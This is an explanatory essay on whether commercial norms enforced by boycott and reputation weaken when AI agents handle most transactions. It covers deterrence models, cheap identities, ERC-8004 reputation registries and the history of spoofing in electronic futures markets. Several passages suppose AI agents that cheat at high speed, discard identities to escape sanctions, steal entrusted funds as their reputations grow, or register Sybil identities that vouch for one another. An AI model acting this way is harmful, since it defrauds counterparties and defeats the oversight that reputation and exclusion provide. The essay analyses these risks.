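# What happens to human norms when AI agents carry out most transactions

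## What keeps human norms in force, and why might AI agents weaken them?

A norm is a shared rule of conduct that people mostly follow and are prepared to penalise others for breaking. Markets depend on norms, such as that firms pay their debts, deliver roughly what they promised, describe their goods more or less honestly and obey the courts. Firms usually do these things with no official watching. Economists, legal scholars and anthropologists have long asked why, and the question has become a practical one since AI systems began to buy, sell and negotiate for people.

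Suppose a court orders a packaging supplier to pay a small haulage firm, and the supplier ignores the order. The haulier complains to some of the supplier's other customers, and a buyer mentions the story at a trade fair. Within a few months, several firms have moved their orders elsewhere. The supplier has quite possibly lost more money than it owed the haulier, even though no bailiff has enforced the order.

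The lost orders are a sanction, any cost that someone imposes for a breach, from a rebuke to a fine or exclusion. The supplier owed nothing to the firms that left, so they were engaging in third-party punishment, a sanction from someone whom the breach did not harm. If only the haulier had stopped dealing with the supplier, that would have been retaliation, and the supplier could easily have absorbed the loss of one small customer. The news spread from the haulier to everyone else through gossip, which is talk about people who are not present.

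Besides ordering payment, the court publicly established that the debt was real and that withholding the money was a breach, so a buyer who had never seen the invoice could take sides without hearing the case again. A classification institution is whatever determines which acts a group counts as breaches. It may be a court, a rulebook, a platform's policy or custom. Classifications set by custom exist only in what people do and, as the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri emphasises, in the beliefs they share.

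### Getting people to punish the same acts

Most explanations of social order attribute obedience either to a government that stands ready to punish or to a natural taste for fairness and following rules. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, object that both take for granted what most needs explaining, which is where the effective government or the taste comes from. They start instead with the punishers. If ordinary people reliably penalise the same acts, anyone looking after their own interests will avoid those acts, and compliance needs no further explanation. But punishing burdens the punisher, who often achieves nothing by acting alone.

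The model behind this argument comes from Hadfield and Weingast's *What is Law?* (2012), which deals with societies where all enforcement is decentralised. It has one seller and two buyers. In each period, a buyer can sign a contract with the seller, who can then do something that is profitable for itself and may hurt the buyer. A buyer can punish the seller only by refusing the next period's contract. Hadfield and Weingast assume that one buyer's refusal is too weak to deter the seller but that refusal by both is strong enough. Suppose, for example, that a breach earns the seller 15 and each refused contract costs it 10. The seller still gains 5 if one buyer refuses, but loses 5 if both do.

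So the buyers need to act together, but they disagree about what a breach is. One regards a week's delay as a broken promise, the other as normal business. Both can see everything the seller does, but neither knows how the other will judge it. A buyer who boycotts alone gives up a useful contract and achieves nothing.

A classification institution solves this by publishing a single scheme that each buyer knows the other is using. The scheme will never exactly match either buyer's own opinions. Each buyer will still follow it, and even boycott over harm to the other, if it condemns enough of the conduct they themselves object to that the occasional boycott is worthwhile. This must be true for every buyer whose participation the punishment requires. If either buyer drops out, the boycott fails and the seller can breach freely, which Hadfield and Weingast call disorder.

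Hadfield and Weingast use the buyers' reasoning to derive the features that a workable classification institution must have. Its rulings must be public and clear, or a buyer cannot tell what the other buyer will conclude. Somebody must have the authority to settle doubtful cases, as the Law Speaker did in medieval Iceland. The rulings must also be stable, because a boycott costs money now and pays off only later, and general enough for a buyer to predict how the institution will treat new situations. These features are close to what legal philosophers such as Lon Fuller call the rule of law, although Hadfield and Weingast derive them from the buyers' self-interest without appealing to justice.

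As evidence for their account, Hadfield and Weingast point to ancient Athens, which had a substantial legal order and no specialised enforcement agency, and to medieval Iceland, medieval European merchants and gold-rush California before it had a state government. These cases show that order without a police force is possible, but not that it arose in the way the model describes. Hadfield and Weingast also cite two decades in which donors spent billions of dollars on bringing legal codes, trained judges and enforcement agencies to poor countries and former Soviet states, where the rule of law mostly did not follow. Corruption is the obvious rival explanation, but since a corrupt court lasts only as long as the people around it put up with it, that explanation leaves open why they do.

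It is less clear why people punish in practice. Experiments cited by Hadfield and Weingast have found that people penalise bad behaviour even when doing so leaves them worse off, and evolutionary theorists have built models in which this tendency survives. People may also fear what their peers will think if they keep dealing with an offender. The two-buyer model requires none of these motives, only that participants pursue their own goals and prefer having deterrence to not having it, so it can be applied to participants who are not human.

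The economist Kaushik Basu argued in *Prelude to Political Economy* (2000) that the police and bailiffs of modern states have not made the boycott redundant. The officer who makes an arrest, the prosecutor who brings the charge and the judge who convicts each decide whether to follow the statute, partly based on whether they expect the others to do their part. If enough of them stopped, people could break the law without consequence, even though its text hadn't changed. Robert Sugden, also an economist, concluded in 2004 that law enforcement is itself a convention and respect for the law is a norm. Commercial contracts also depend on how other people respond to a breach. Suing is slow and expensive, and contracts hold in large part because a firm known for breaking them struggles to find new partners.

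### AI agents as buyers and sellers

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a general instruction, plans, and acts in the world without approval of each step. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and the other side of a transaction is the counterparty. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) illustrates the ambition for such agents with a test proposed by the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which an agent is told to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting from $100,000. *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (Hadfield, 2024) describes what that would take. The agent would need to control a bank account and be able to enter into contracts. It would research a market, open an online shop and build a commercial reputation, and it might have to hire people or respond to a claim that it had broken a contract. Human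 norms apply to nearly all of these activities.

Consumers already have agents that shop. Meta launched one, Muse, in August 2026, and by 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). That figure measures reach more than sales, but there are also signs of real spending. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, demand was high enough that Meta's chief executive had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale.

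Figures on web traffic look more dramatic but need more careful interpretation. In July 2026, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear reported in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. They were writing for Cloudflare, a company whose network sits in front of more than a fifth of the web. Much of that non-human traffic has nothing to do with trade. In June 2026, 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify were made to collect training data for AI models. According to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, the security firm Human Security analysed traffic from 2025 and found that agents carrying out tasks in a browser made up only about 1.7% of the traffic that AI systems generated.

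That small share is growing very quickly. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a Cloudflare figure showing that requests from AI agents increased by more than 1,700%, and Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), published on 30 September, describes agents as the fastest-growing part of automated traffic. Shoppers seem willing to use them. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy BCG, which Hadfield and colleagues also cite, 42% of consumers said they would let AI shop entirely on their behalf in at least one product category. Agents do not yet carry out most transactions, so the argument about how they will affect norms is largely about where this growth leads.

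### How enforcement could erode

Suppose AI agents now do the buying for most customers of the packaging supplier described earlier. The customers instruct their agents to find sound boxes, delivered on time, at a low price. The supplier meets these criteria, so the agents keep ordering. The supplier now loses almost nothing by ignoring the court, and the manager who decides whether to pay the next judgment knows it.

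The central argument for expecting norms to weaken is that people obey norms partly because others will stop dealing with anyone who doesn't. If AI agents replace those others and keep dealing with people who break norms, part of the reason to obey disappears. An agent could be honest in all its own transactions and still weaken norms by buying from whoever offers the best terms.

If an agent that never boycotts replaces one buyer in the two-buyer model, the remaining human can still refuse a contract. That would cost the seller 10, but the breach earns 15, so the seller goes ahead. The human can work this out too and has no reason to sacrifice a contract for nothing, so neither buyer punishes the seller.

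Hadfield raised the underlying concern in 2024. Public debate about AI then focused on machines that might set out to destroy humanity, but Hadfield was more worried about AI disrupting the norms, rules and institutions that let people depend on strangers. The argument rests on three claims about agents, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

Agents may fail to notice breaches. In the model, both buyers see everything the seller does. In real markets, people learn of breaches partly through gossip and trade news, which they absorb without trying. An agent that compares suppliers on price, quality and delivery record relies on the data it has, which may well not include a court order in somebody else's dispute. Recognising a breach also takes judgement. An accusation of tax dodging by strangers on social media is different from a court's guilty verdict, and a firm that is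 appealing against a judgment is different from one that has simply decided not to pay. No instruction can settle all such cases beforehand. Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to the incompleteness of contracts, which never cover every contingency. People fill the gaps by working out how those around them would judge the matter, and an agent would have to do something similar.

Even an agent that notices a supplier cheating may keep buying from it. Dropping a cheap supplier costs the principal money immediately, while the benefit is spread thinly over everyone who trades in that market. A human purchasing manager might still do it out of anger, concern about what colleagues would say, or regard for the firm's long-term interests. An agent set up to get the best terms has no such motive unless someone builds one in or includes it in the instructions, and a principal who would never knowingly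 deal with a cheat may not think to mention it. Human buyers are also tempted by low prices, but the claim is that agents would give in more often.

Finally, agents may act too fast for anyone else to penalise them. In the model, the enforcement lag, which is the time between a breach and its sanction, is short because the boycott begins in the next period. Gossip takes days or weeks and courts take months, while software can close many deals at once, around the clock. If a seller manages two breaches before the boycott begins, it has earned 30 in the example above, and a joint boycott that costs it 20 no longer deters it, however willing the buyers are. Tracing the offender takes more time. Hadfield expected that finding the person behind an agent would often be neither cheap nor easy, and that people would enforce rules less often as enforcement grew more expensive. Agents can also split,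 merge and copy themselves, as Hadfield and colleagues point out, so by the time word spreads it may be unclear whom to shun.

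## How much enforcement is lost when agents replace people, and does speed matter?

A small model can show how many people might be replaced by agents before a norm breaks down. Its numbers are made up, so it illustrates how the parts of enforcement interact but doesn't predict what would happen in any real market.

A seller gains g by breaching a norm once. The breach comes to light with probability p. If it does, a share h of the seller's counterparties refuse to deal over the next T deals, each of which is worth v to the seller. The breach therefore costs the seller p·h·T·v on average, and a seller that cares only about money will obey the norm as long as

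p·h·T·v ≥ g

Suppose that a seller gains 50 from a breach, half of all breaches are discovered, and a boycott covers 40 deals worth 5 each. If every counterparty joins the boycott, a seller whose breach is discovered loses 200, so the expected loss from a breach is 100, twice the gain. If agents that keep buying whatever the seller has done replace some of the counterparties, only a share h still boycotts. When agents make up a fifth of the counterparties, h is 0.8 and the expected loss is 80, which is still more than the gain. The norm fails once h drops below 0.5, because the expected loss is then less than 50.

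This version probably overstates how robust enforcement is, because it assumes that breaches come to light equally often whoever the counterparties are. But the people who boycott are often the ones who notice breaches and gossip about them. If p is instead 0.5h, each replacement removes both a boycotter and a source of news, and the norm fails once h drops below about 0.71.

| Share of counterparties who sanction (h) | Expected loss if p stays at 0.5 | Expected loss if p = 0.5h |
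|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 64 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 49 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 16 |

The gain from a breach is 50 in every row. In the right-hand column, sellers obey the norm as long as at least 80% of counterparties sanction, but break it when only 70% do. Compliance can therefore collapse suddenly even if agents replace people gradually. A regulator who counted breaches would get no warning, because the count would stay at zero while the expected loss from a breach fell by half.

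The collapse is this sharp only because the sellers are identical. If their temptations were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the share of sellers obeying the norm would fall smoothly as agents took over. With h at 0.7, 70% would obey in the first version and 49% in the second. But the collapse could become sharp again if people stopped punishing when they noticed that others had stopped, as they have a reason to do in Hadfield and Weingast's two-buyer model. In that case h would keep falling even if agents replaced nobody else.

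### Knowing whether anyone still punishes

When everyone obeys a norm, nobody gets punished, so people have little chance to learn how large h is. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that rules with no obvious point help people learn this. It calls a rule important if obeying it directly benefits somebody else, as with speed limits, and silly if it doesn't, as with many dress codes.

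The main example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used 9. They keep the arrows warm in smoke and use only dark feathers, neither of which seems to make an arrow work better. One man makes his arrows much too long and puts bright feathers on them, and the others mock him. Joining in the mockery takes almost no effort, and it shows the rest of the group that the mocker will punish someone who breaks a norm.

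Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea by simulating groups of 100 members. In each interaction, one member is the potential victim of a rule-breaker and another is a bystander. The rule-breaker holds back only if the bystander is a punisher. Punishers signal beforehand that they will punish, which slightly reduces their payoff. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not, so staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Members don't know the true share, so they estimate it from the bystanders they see, and they can leave the group.

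In one experiment, 60% of members were punishers, but members were very unsure of this at the start. When nine in ten interactions concerned silly rules, about three-quarters of the 1,000 simulated groups lasted 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed more often or lost most of their members before they stabilised. In another experiment, only 40% were punishers, so members were better off leaving, and the groups with the most silly rules broke up fastest. Silly rules helped in both cases because members saw ten bystanders in the time it would otherwise have taken to see one. The rules were only a burden when members already had a good idea of how many punishers there were, and they helped only if signalling took little effort.

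*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to artificial agents that learn by trial and error, and finds that silly rules help them learn both to enforce rules and to comply with them. *Reading the Room* (2026) examines whether language models can pick up such rules from a community's reactions, using 48 arbitrary norms chosen because they are unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data.

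Trade has many silly rules, such as customs about how quickly to answer a message or whom to thank after a deal. An AI purchasing agent has no obvious reason to follow them. If agents ignore them, the people who remain in the market lose an easy way to check whether others still enforce norms. They might go on trusting a norm that has lost its enforcers, or panic and abandon one that still has enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether large numbers of artificial agents that ignore silly rules would have the same effect as removing the rules, but they leave the question open.

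### What traders need to know about each other

The model's p depends on whether somebody learns of the breach and whether the news reaches the people who would otherwise make the next deals. Breaches are fairly easy to discover and report in small groups. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe exclusion as a powerful threat wherever members can observe one another accurately. Economists have proved several theorems about what larger groups need.

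Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation among changing partners even when each member knows only their own experience. Under a "contagion" strategy, traders deal honestly until somebody cheats them, then cheat everyone from then on. The cheating eventually comes back to whoever started it, and the prospect of this deters people from cheating first. Cheating spreads exponentially at first, so it reaches most of even a large population fairly soon.

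But contagion is too fragile to rely on. In its simplest form, a single mistake can set it off. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) also describes a theorem, which Wolitzky proved with Takuo Sugaya, about communities in which each member has a small chance of being someone who always cheats. If members cannot recognise one another, cooperation almost disappears once the community is large enough, however patient its members are. One extra cheat barely changes how much cheating everyone sees, so an honest trader who starts cheating loses very little. The same thing happens even when traders recognise one another, if any given pair meets too rarely.

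Gossip can rescue cooperation by spreading news of each individual's standing among partners fast enough for the group to punish that individual. If an agent replaces one of those partners and doesn't pass on what it knows, the news no longer spreads through that partner.

Traders can learn how others have behaved from a record-keeper as well as from gossip. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) studied this alternative in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*. They first proved that if all traders know how others have behaved, a boycott can keep everyone honest even when no two traders meet often. They then considered the opposite extreme, in which no two traders ever meet twice and nobody knows a partner's past, so everyone cheats at every opportunity.

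Adding a judge who keeps records restores honesty. Before a deal, each trader pays a small fee to ask the judge whether the other has any unpaid judgments. If one of them then cheats, the victim can pay to bring a complaint, and the judge awards damages. The judge can't force anyone to pay, but an unpaid judgment stays on the record, and future partners who see it will refuse to deal honestly with the debtor. Traders have a reason to ask, because only those who have asked can complain later, and partners cheat anyone who hasn't. The judge only needs to report whether a trader has an unpaid judgment, not the trader's full history.

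The arrangement works only if asking, complaining and paying are cheap enough relative to the value of future trade. In the most demanding case that Milgrom and colleagues work through, cheating earns seven times the profit of an honest deal. A query costs a third of that honest profit, a complaint costs three times as much as the honest profit, and half of any assets transferred as compensation are lost. Traders still stay honest if they value each future deal at 90% or more of the one before it. At 90%, all future deals together are worth nine times a single deal's profit, or six times after query fees, which equals the extra profit from cheating once.

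Milgrom and colleagues based the judge on the law merchant, the commercial code that medieval European traders developed, and on the Champagne fairs, international markets of the 12th and 13th centuries. But Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that public courts enforced contracts there. The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of courts, and by the 1260s their fair-wardens could confiscate goods, levy fines and imprison people. The authorities also used exclusion. In 1242–3, after Piacenzans kidnapped and robbed merchants on their way to the fairs, the count threatened to ban all merchants from Piacenza unless the victims were compensated. So the fairs don't show that a record-keeper and a boycott can enforce contracts without a state, although the theorem still shows what a record-keeper contributes.

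### When the cheat is fast

The analysis so far does not depend on how quickly anyone trades. Suppose now that the cheat makes r deals a day and breaches every one for L days, the enforcement lag, before anyone reacts. The breaches then come to light with probability p, and if they do, a share h of counterparties shut the cheat out for D days. The gain g and the value v now refer to a single small deal.

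The cheat gains g·r·L and can expect to lose p·h·v·r·D. Both amounts contain r, so it cancels, and deterrence holds whenever

p·h·v·D ≥ g·L

Suppose a trader gains 1 from each breach and 0.5 from each honest deal. It can cheat for one day before anyone reacts, and it then has a 50% chance of being exposed and boycotted by everyone for 30 days. At 10 deals a day, it gains 10 by cheating, and its expected loss from the boycott is 75. At 10,000 deals a day, it gains 10,000, and its expected loss is 75,000. A faster trader takes more before anyone reacts, but it also has more business to lose, so speed alone does not defeat deterrence.

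A long lag can make cheating profitable. With these numbers, that happens once the lag exceeds 7.5 days, or 3.75 days if half the counterparties are agents that never sanction. Two quick breaches were profitable in the two-buyer example because the lag had grown but the boycott hadn't.

A theorem about price-fixing rests on similar reasoning. As Wolitzky recounts, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston asked in 1990 whether firms find it easier to collude when they meet in many markets at once. The number of markets makes no difference if the markets are identical, profits add up across them, and everyone can see everything, because a firm that cheats will cheat in all of them and be punished in all of them.

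Real markets often break these conditions, and speed can then matter. Wolitzky cites a 2007 result by Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz, in which two firms cannot collude if they act very frequently and see only noisy signals of each other's conduct. Each short interval contains too little information to tell cheating from bad luck. Regulators want to prevent collusion, but the same difficulty could affect a useful norm. A buyer who sees one failed delivery among thousands of automated orders may be unable to tell whether the seller cheated.

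Speed also increases the harm to victims, whether or not deterrence works. If each breach costs its victim 2, a day of cheating does 20 of damage at 10 deals a day and 20,000 at 10,000 deals a day, before the first sanction. Deterrence doesn't prevent software faults, because they don't result from weighing gains against losses. Fast automated markets can do a lot of damage before people react, as in the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

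### Cheap new identities

The cancellation assumes that the cheat stays around to bear its losses. If it can instead switch to a new identity at a cost of c, and other traders treat the newcomer like anyone else, exclusion never costs it more than c, however much business it had.

Suppose a new identity costs 100 (c = 100) and the other numbers stay the same. A cheat that makes 10 deals a day gains only 10, so cheating loses money if it has to buy a new identity. At 1,000 deals a day, it gains 1,000, pays 100, keeps 900 and can start again the next morning. Cheating is profitable above 100 deals a day even if the cheat replaces its identity every time. If it replaces its identity only when it is found out, which happens half the time, the threshold falls to 50. Speed now weakens enforcement, because the gain grows with the number of deals while the penalty stays the same.

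People could escape a bad reputation by changing names long before AI agents existed. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analysed this problem for the early internet, where changing names was easy. In its model, random pairs of players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and newcomers replace a fixed share of the players each period. Everyone can cooperate if names are permanent, because players need only punish whoever misbehaved last time. But if players can change names freely, a cheat can escape that punishment by returning as a newcomer.

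Cooperation can survive if newcomers cooperate with established players who sometimes cheat them, because this makes starting again under a new identity unattractive. Friedman and Resnick proved that no arrangement does significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when identities are easy to replace, and honest newcomers suffer from it too.

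The loss from requiring dues of newcomers depends on turnover. If full cooperation is worth 1 per player per period and a share α of players leave each period, the group can reliably achieve at most 1 − α/(2 − α). That is about 0.95 when a tenth of players leave and 0.86 when a quarter do. The loss could therefore be large in a market full of agents that people create for one task and then discard, since nearly every agent would be a newcomer.

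Charging for identities avoids the mistreatment, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat keeps poor people out, and the fee that does the most good overall may still be too low to stop the richest. Similarly, a fee that deters a cheat making 10,000 deals a day in the model above would exclude an honest trader who makes 10. Friedman and Resnick preferred "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A trusted intermediary gives each person one name per community and certifies that they have no other, and encryption prevents the intermediary from learning which name belongs to whom. People can still join under uncertified names, but others then have good reason to distrust them.

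Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) apply the problem to AI agents in *Tempting the Agent*. A good reputation is worth keeping because it brings in business, but that business also gives the agent more to steal. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 units of other people's money each day, charges 5% and could steal 60%. Stealing would bring in 600 instead of 50, a difference of 550. If its reputation grows and it handles 10,000, the difference becomes 5,500, while the cost of starting again stays the same. An agent can therefore behave well for months and become more tempted to cheat as it becomes more trusted. Gatta and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out future income. If a lost reputation takes long enough to rebuild, the agent may still prefer to stay honest.

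One remedy they study is a deposit that grows with the amount the agent handles, which the agent loses if it cheats. This makes the penalty grow with the volume of business again, which a fixed price for identities does not. But the deposit ties up money that an honest agent could use elsewhere, so a market that requires too large a deposit makes honest work less profitable.

### Agents as record-keepers

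Agents might also strengthen enforcement, because they can log every deal, report every failure and check a counterparty's record before each purchase. People forget, lose paperwork and hesitate to complain. Wolitzky reports strong evidence that in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other, sellers answered bad ratings with bad ratings of their own. Such retaliation gives a cheated buyer a reason to keep quiet. In 2008, eBay changed its system so that only sellers received ratings.

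This would make a large difference in the models above. If the chance of exposure in the first model rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the norm survives until h falls below 0.28, so agents that never sanction could replace more than 70% of the counterparties. If the lag falls from a day to a minute, a cheat that pays 100 for each new identity has to make more than 144,000 deals a day to profit. Software could also cut the cost of asking Milgrom and colleagues' judge about a partner to almost nothing. In their most demanding case, future trade would then be worth nine times a deal's profit instead of six, which leaves a margin where there was none.

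This argument is right about what agents could do, but it holds only if the logs are shared, relevant and true. A principal may prefer to keep its agent's records private. A log can show that a delivery came four days late without settling whether that was a breach. According to *Anduin* (2026), autonomous agents cannot efficiently use the brand reputations, reviews and legal recourse that human commerce relies on, so somebody has to build records they can use.

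ERC-8004, an early attempt to let AI agents build reputations, has gone badly. It is a set of public registries on blockchains (shared ledgers that no single operator controls) where agents can register an identity and anyone who has dealt with them can leave a rating. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined its records on three blockchains from its launch in January 2026 to 13 May. They counted more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3% to 15% on each blockchain had a valid registration file that listed a service.

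The ratings were worth very little because the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was 5.5 US cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still do so from another account. Using many false identities in this way is called a Sybil attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that registers many identities that vouch for one another, so that another agent checking the records sees a popular, well-reviewed trader.

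Xiong and colleagues found signs of coordinated false identities among 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. After they removed the suspect ratings, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum had no valid feedback left, compared with 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base. False reports are just as easy to make. A single extreme rating could have cut the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to zero, despite its 1,552 ratings, because the registry sets almost no limit on the numbers reviewers enter. Buyers who know this have good reason to ignore bad ratings, which lowers h as well as p.

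These figures come from an open system in its first months. Its designers warn against using unfiltered averages and expect other services to screen the reviewers. A planned registry for independent checks had not yet launched. A platform that verifies its sellers' businesses and bank accounts would be much harder to fool. But the study shows that recording everything in public achieves little when identities cost almost nothing. *Anduin* describes calculating ratings from payments that agents have already made, so that inventing a history costs real money. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* instead recommends tying each agent to a human principal, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person.

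The models cannot predict these outcomes because they assume values for the quantities that matter most. Researchers need to measure how often breaches come to light when agents do the trading, how many accusations are false, and how long the enforcement lag is compared with the exclusion that follows. They also need to know what a new identity costs relative to what a fast agent can gain before anyone stops it. The most important quantity is h, the share of counterparties that act on a known breach, which has to be measured for both agents and the people who still trade alongside them. Good records cannot make up for a very low h. In the first model, if every breach comes to light but only a fifth of counterparties act on it, the seller gains 50 and loses 40, so it breaks the norm.

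## What happened to trading-floor norms when markets became electronic?

Financial exchanges replaced people with software well before AI agents existed, so their history is a test of whether norms weaken after such a change. The software was much simpler than AI agents, but the people it replaced had watched one another closely and punished certain breaches on the spot.

### Dealing by hand signal

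A futures contract commits one side to buy something, and the other to sell it, at a set price on a future date. In Chicago, traders made these contracts in pits, octagonal or circular arenas with steps around the sides so that everyone could see and hear everyone else. *Mechanizing the Merc* (MacKenzie, 2015), a history of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange drawn mainly from interviews, describes how a deal worked. A trader shouted a bid or offer, or signalled it by hand. Palms facing the body meant a bid to buy, and palms facing away meant an offer to sell. Vertical fingers gave the quantity and horizontal fingers the last digit of the price. Another trader completed the deal by accepting with his or her voice or by eye contact. The contracts were often worth $250,000 or more each.

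If the price moved after two traders had agreed a deal with a nod, the losing side had a reason to deny it, and no court could realistically enforce the agreement. Pit traders enforced deals through exclusion. According to MacKenzie's *Spoofing* (2015), a trader who reneged on one deal risked being unable to trade with anyone else in the pit, perhaps permanently.

A cheated trader could stop dealing with the offender within seconds and tell the neighbours why. This threat was credible because traders could hardly avoid one another. The same people came to the same pit year after year and knew each other by nickname, and one trader compared it to being in high school forever. Another told MacKenzie, "Your reputation was everything." Traders also had little to argue about, because everyone agreed that going back on a deal was a breach.

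Traders enforced vaguer norms too. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015) recounts the sociologist Wayne Baker's 1984 report that traders "froze out" colleagues who sold while prices were falling. Brokers brought customers' orders to the pit and expected favours in return. A broker who urgently needed to sell ten contracts could call on traders to buy them. These accounts rest on observation and traders' memories, so they can't establish how often anyone reneged or how reliably traders in the pit responded.

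### Trading with nobody in particular

The Mercantile Exchange opened its electronic system, Globex, in 1992. It ran only from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m., because members had approved it on condition that it not compete with the pits while they were open. Brokers' incomes depended on the pits, and one supporter of automation told MacKenzie that people had spat in his face. The exchange took nearly two decades to automate.

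*How Algorithms Interact* (MacKenzie, 2019) describes the system that replaced shouting on the trading floor. Traders' computers send bids and offers to the exchange, which lists them in an electronic order book. Suppose the highest bid for a share is $44.99 and the lowest offer is $45.00, so both wait in the book. If somebody then sends an order to sell at $44.99, a program called the matching engine pairs it with the bid and completes the trade. The exchange sends its subscribers the details of the trade without the traders' names.

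Electronic matching almost eliminated reneging. A trader can cancel an order while it is waiting, but once the matching engine matches it with another order, the trade has happened and neither side can deny it. Traders no longer need to trust each other, so they don't need to know who is on the other side.

Anonymity also stopped traders from punishing misconduct as they had in the pit, by refusing to deal with the offender. Traders who suspect foul play cannot see who placed the order, so they cannot warn others about that trader. Nor can they avoid that trader in future, because the matching engine assigns their counterparties. In the earlier deterrence model, the share of counterparties who shun a known offender falls to zero, even if all of them would be willing to.

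The exchange still knows who placed each order. It wrote to Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in west London, to say that it expected orders to be made in good faith. Traders therefore kept a persistent identity when trading moved to computers, but only the exchange and the authorities could use it to punish them.

Electronic markets could have worked differently. In March 1989 the Chicago Board of Trade, the Mercantile Exchange's great rival, announced Aurora, a system it was developing with Apple and two other technology companies. Aurora would have shown the traders making the best bids and offers as icons on a screen. Users would have clicked on the trader they wanted to deal with, so they could presumably have kept avoiding cheats. Aurora failed, for reasons MacKenzie describes as contingent.

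In foreign exchange, bank dealers could still identify their counterparts, whom they messaged through a Reuters service. The sociologists Karin Knorr Cetina and Urs Bruegger studied such dealers and argued, according to Beunza and Millo, that trading through screens need not stop people from maintaining relationships and enforcing norms. If they are right, anonymity damaged the pit's way of enforcing norms more than computers did.

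### How a bluff became a crime

Spoofing means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it. It works because traders and their programs study the order book for signs of supply and demand.

In MacKenzie's example, a spoofer first sells five futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $500,000 in total. The best bids and the best offers are each for 500 futures. The spoofer then offers another 1,000, priced slightly above the best offer so that nobody is likely to buy them. A program might give half weight to offers one step away from the best price, so it would count the equivalent of 1,000 futures for sale against 500 wanted and predict a fall. Sellers lower their prices, and the spoofer cancels the large offer and buys back five futures. If the price has fallen by 0.02%, the spoofer has made $100 in a few seconds and can do it again.

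The spoofer risks having somebody accept the fake offer first. The spoofer would then have sold futures worth $100 million, and a 0.02% rise in their price would cost $20,000, as much as 200 successful spoofs earn.

Spoofing was harder in the pits because traders had to do it in front of everyone, but pit traders did not punish it. One told MacKenzie that they saw it as like bluffing in poker, and in some ways admired it. This attitude persisted after most trading had left the pits. An exchange's head of surveillance told the sociologist Jakob Arnoldi that only five years earlier, people would have blamed the victim for programming a stupid algorithm.

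A Chicago trader told MacKenzie that by 2014 most new orders in the futures market were fake. Hersch's *You Can Bluff but You Should Not Spoof* cites a far lower figure for the Korea Exchange, where researchers classified about 0.81% of orders as spoofs. The researchers counted only large orders placed well away from the market price and withdrawn after the trader placed an order on the opposite side. Their definition would miss subtler spoofs, while the Chicago claim is one trader's impression of a different market.

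The US Congress expressly banned spoofing in 2010, in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis. Prosecutors brought the first criminal case in October 2014, against Michael Coscia, a New Jersey futures trader. He was sentenced to three years in prison in July 2016. British police arrested Sarao in April 2015 on American charges. He denied wrongdoing at first but pleaded guilty in 2016.

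Before these cases, regulators and exchanges had imposed fines that traders could treat as a business expense. The threat of prison seems to have had more effect. The Chicago trader told MacKenzie that his firm's programs detected much less spoofing in the three weeks after Coscia's indictment. But some traders had apparently switched to a subtler technique, finding out which other orders were real by placing orders that they still meant to cancel.

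So automation weakened some norms but also created one. Arnoldi argues that the new norm arose because regulators wanted to make markets safe for algorithms. MacKenzie adds that the order book had become central to the market, and people increasingly felt that every order in it should be genuine.

The new norm against spoofing remained controversial. Cooper, Davis and Van Vliet argued in 2016 that traders, like poker players, enter the market knowing that others will try to deceive them. Hersch objects that people who move to a high-crime area because they can't afford to live elsewhere have not consented to crime. Hersch also argues that spoofing damages the economic purpose of speculative trading, whereas poker has no such purpose. Traders could not agree on whether spoofing was acceptable, so the statute settled the question by prohibiting it.

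### Proving what a trader intended

Honest traders routinely cancel orders because prices move or they change their minds. Hersch cites official figures showing that completed trades in exchange-traded products, such as funds whose shares trade on an exchange, amounted to only about 0.2% of order volume. Flagging every unfilled order as a possible spoof would therefore flag almost all the order volume in these products. A spoof differs from an honest order mainly in the trader's intention when placing it.

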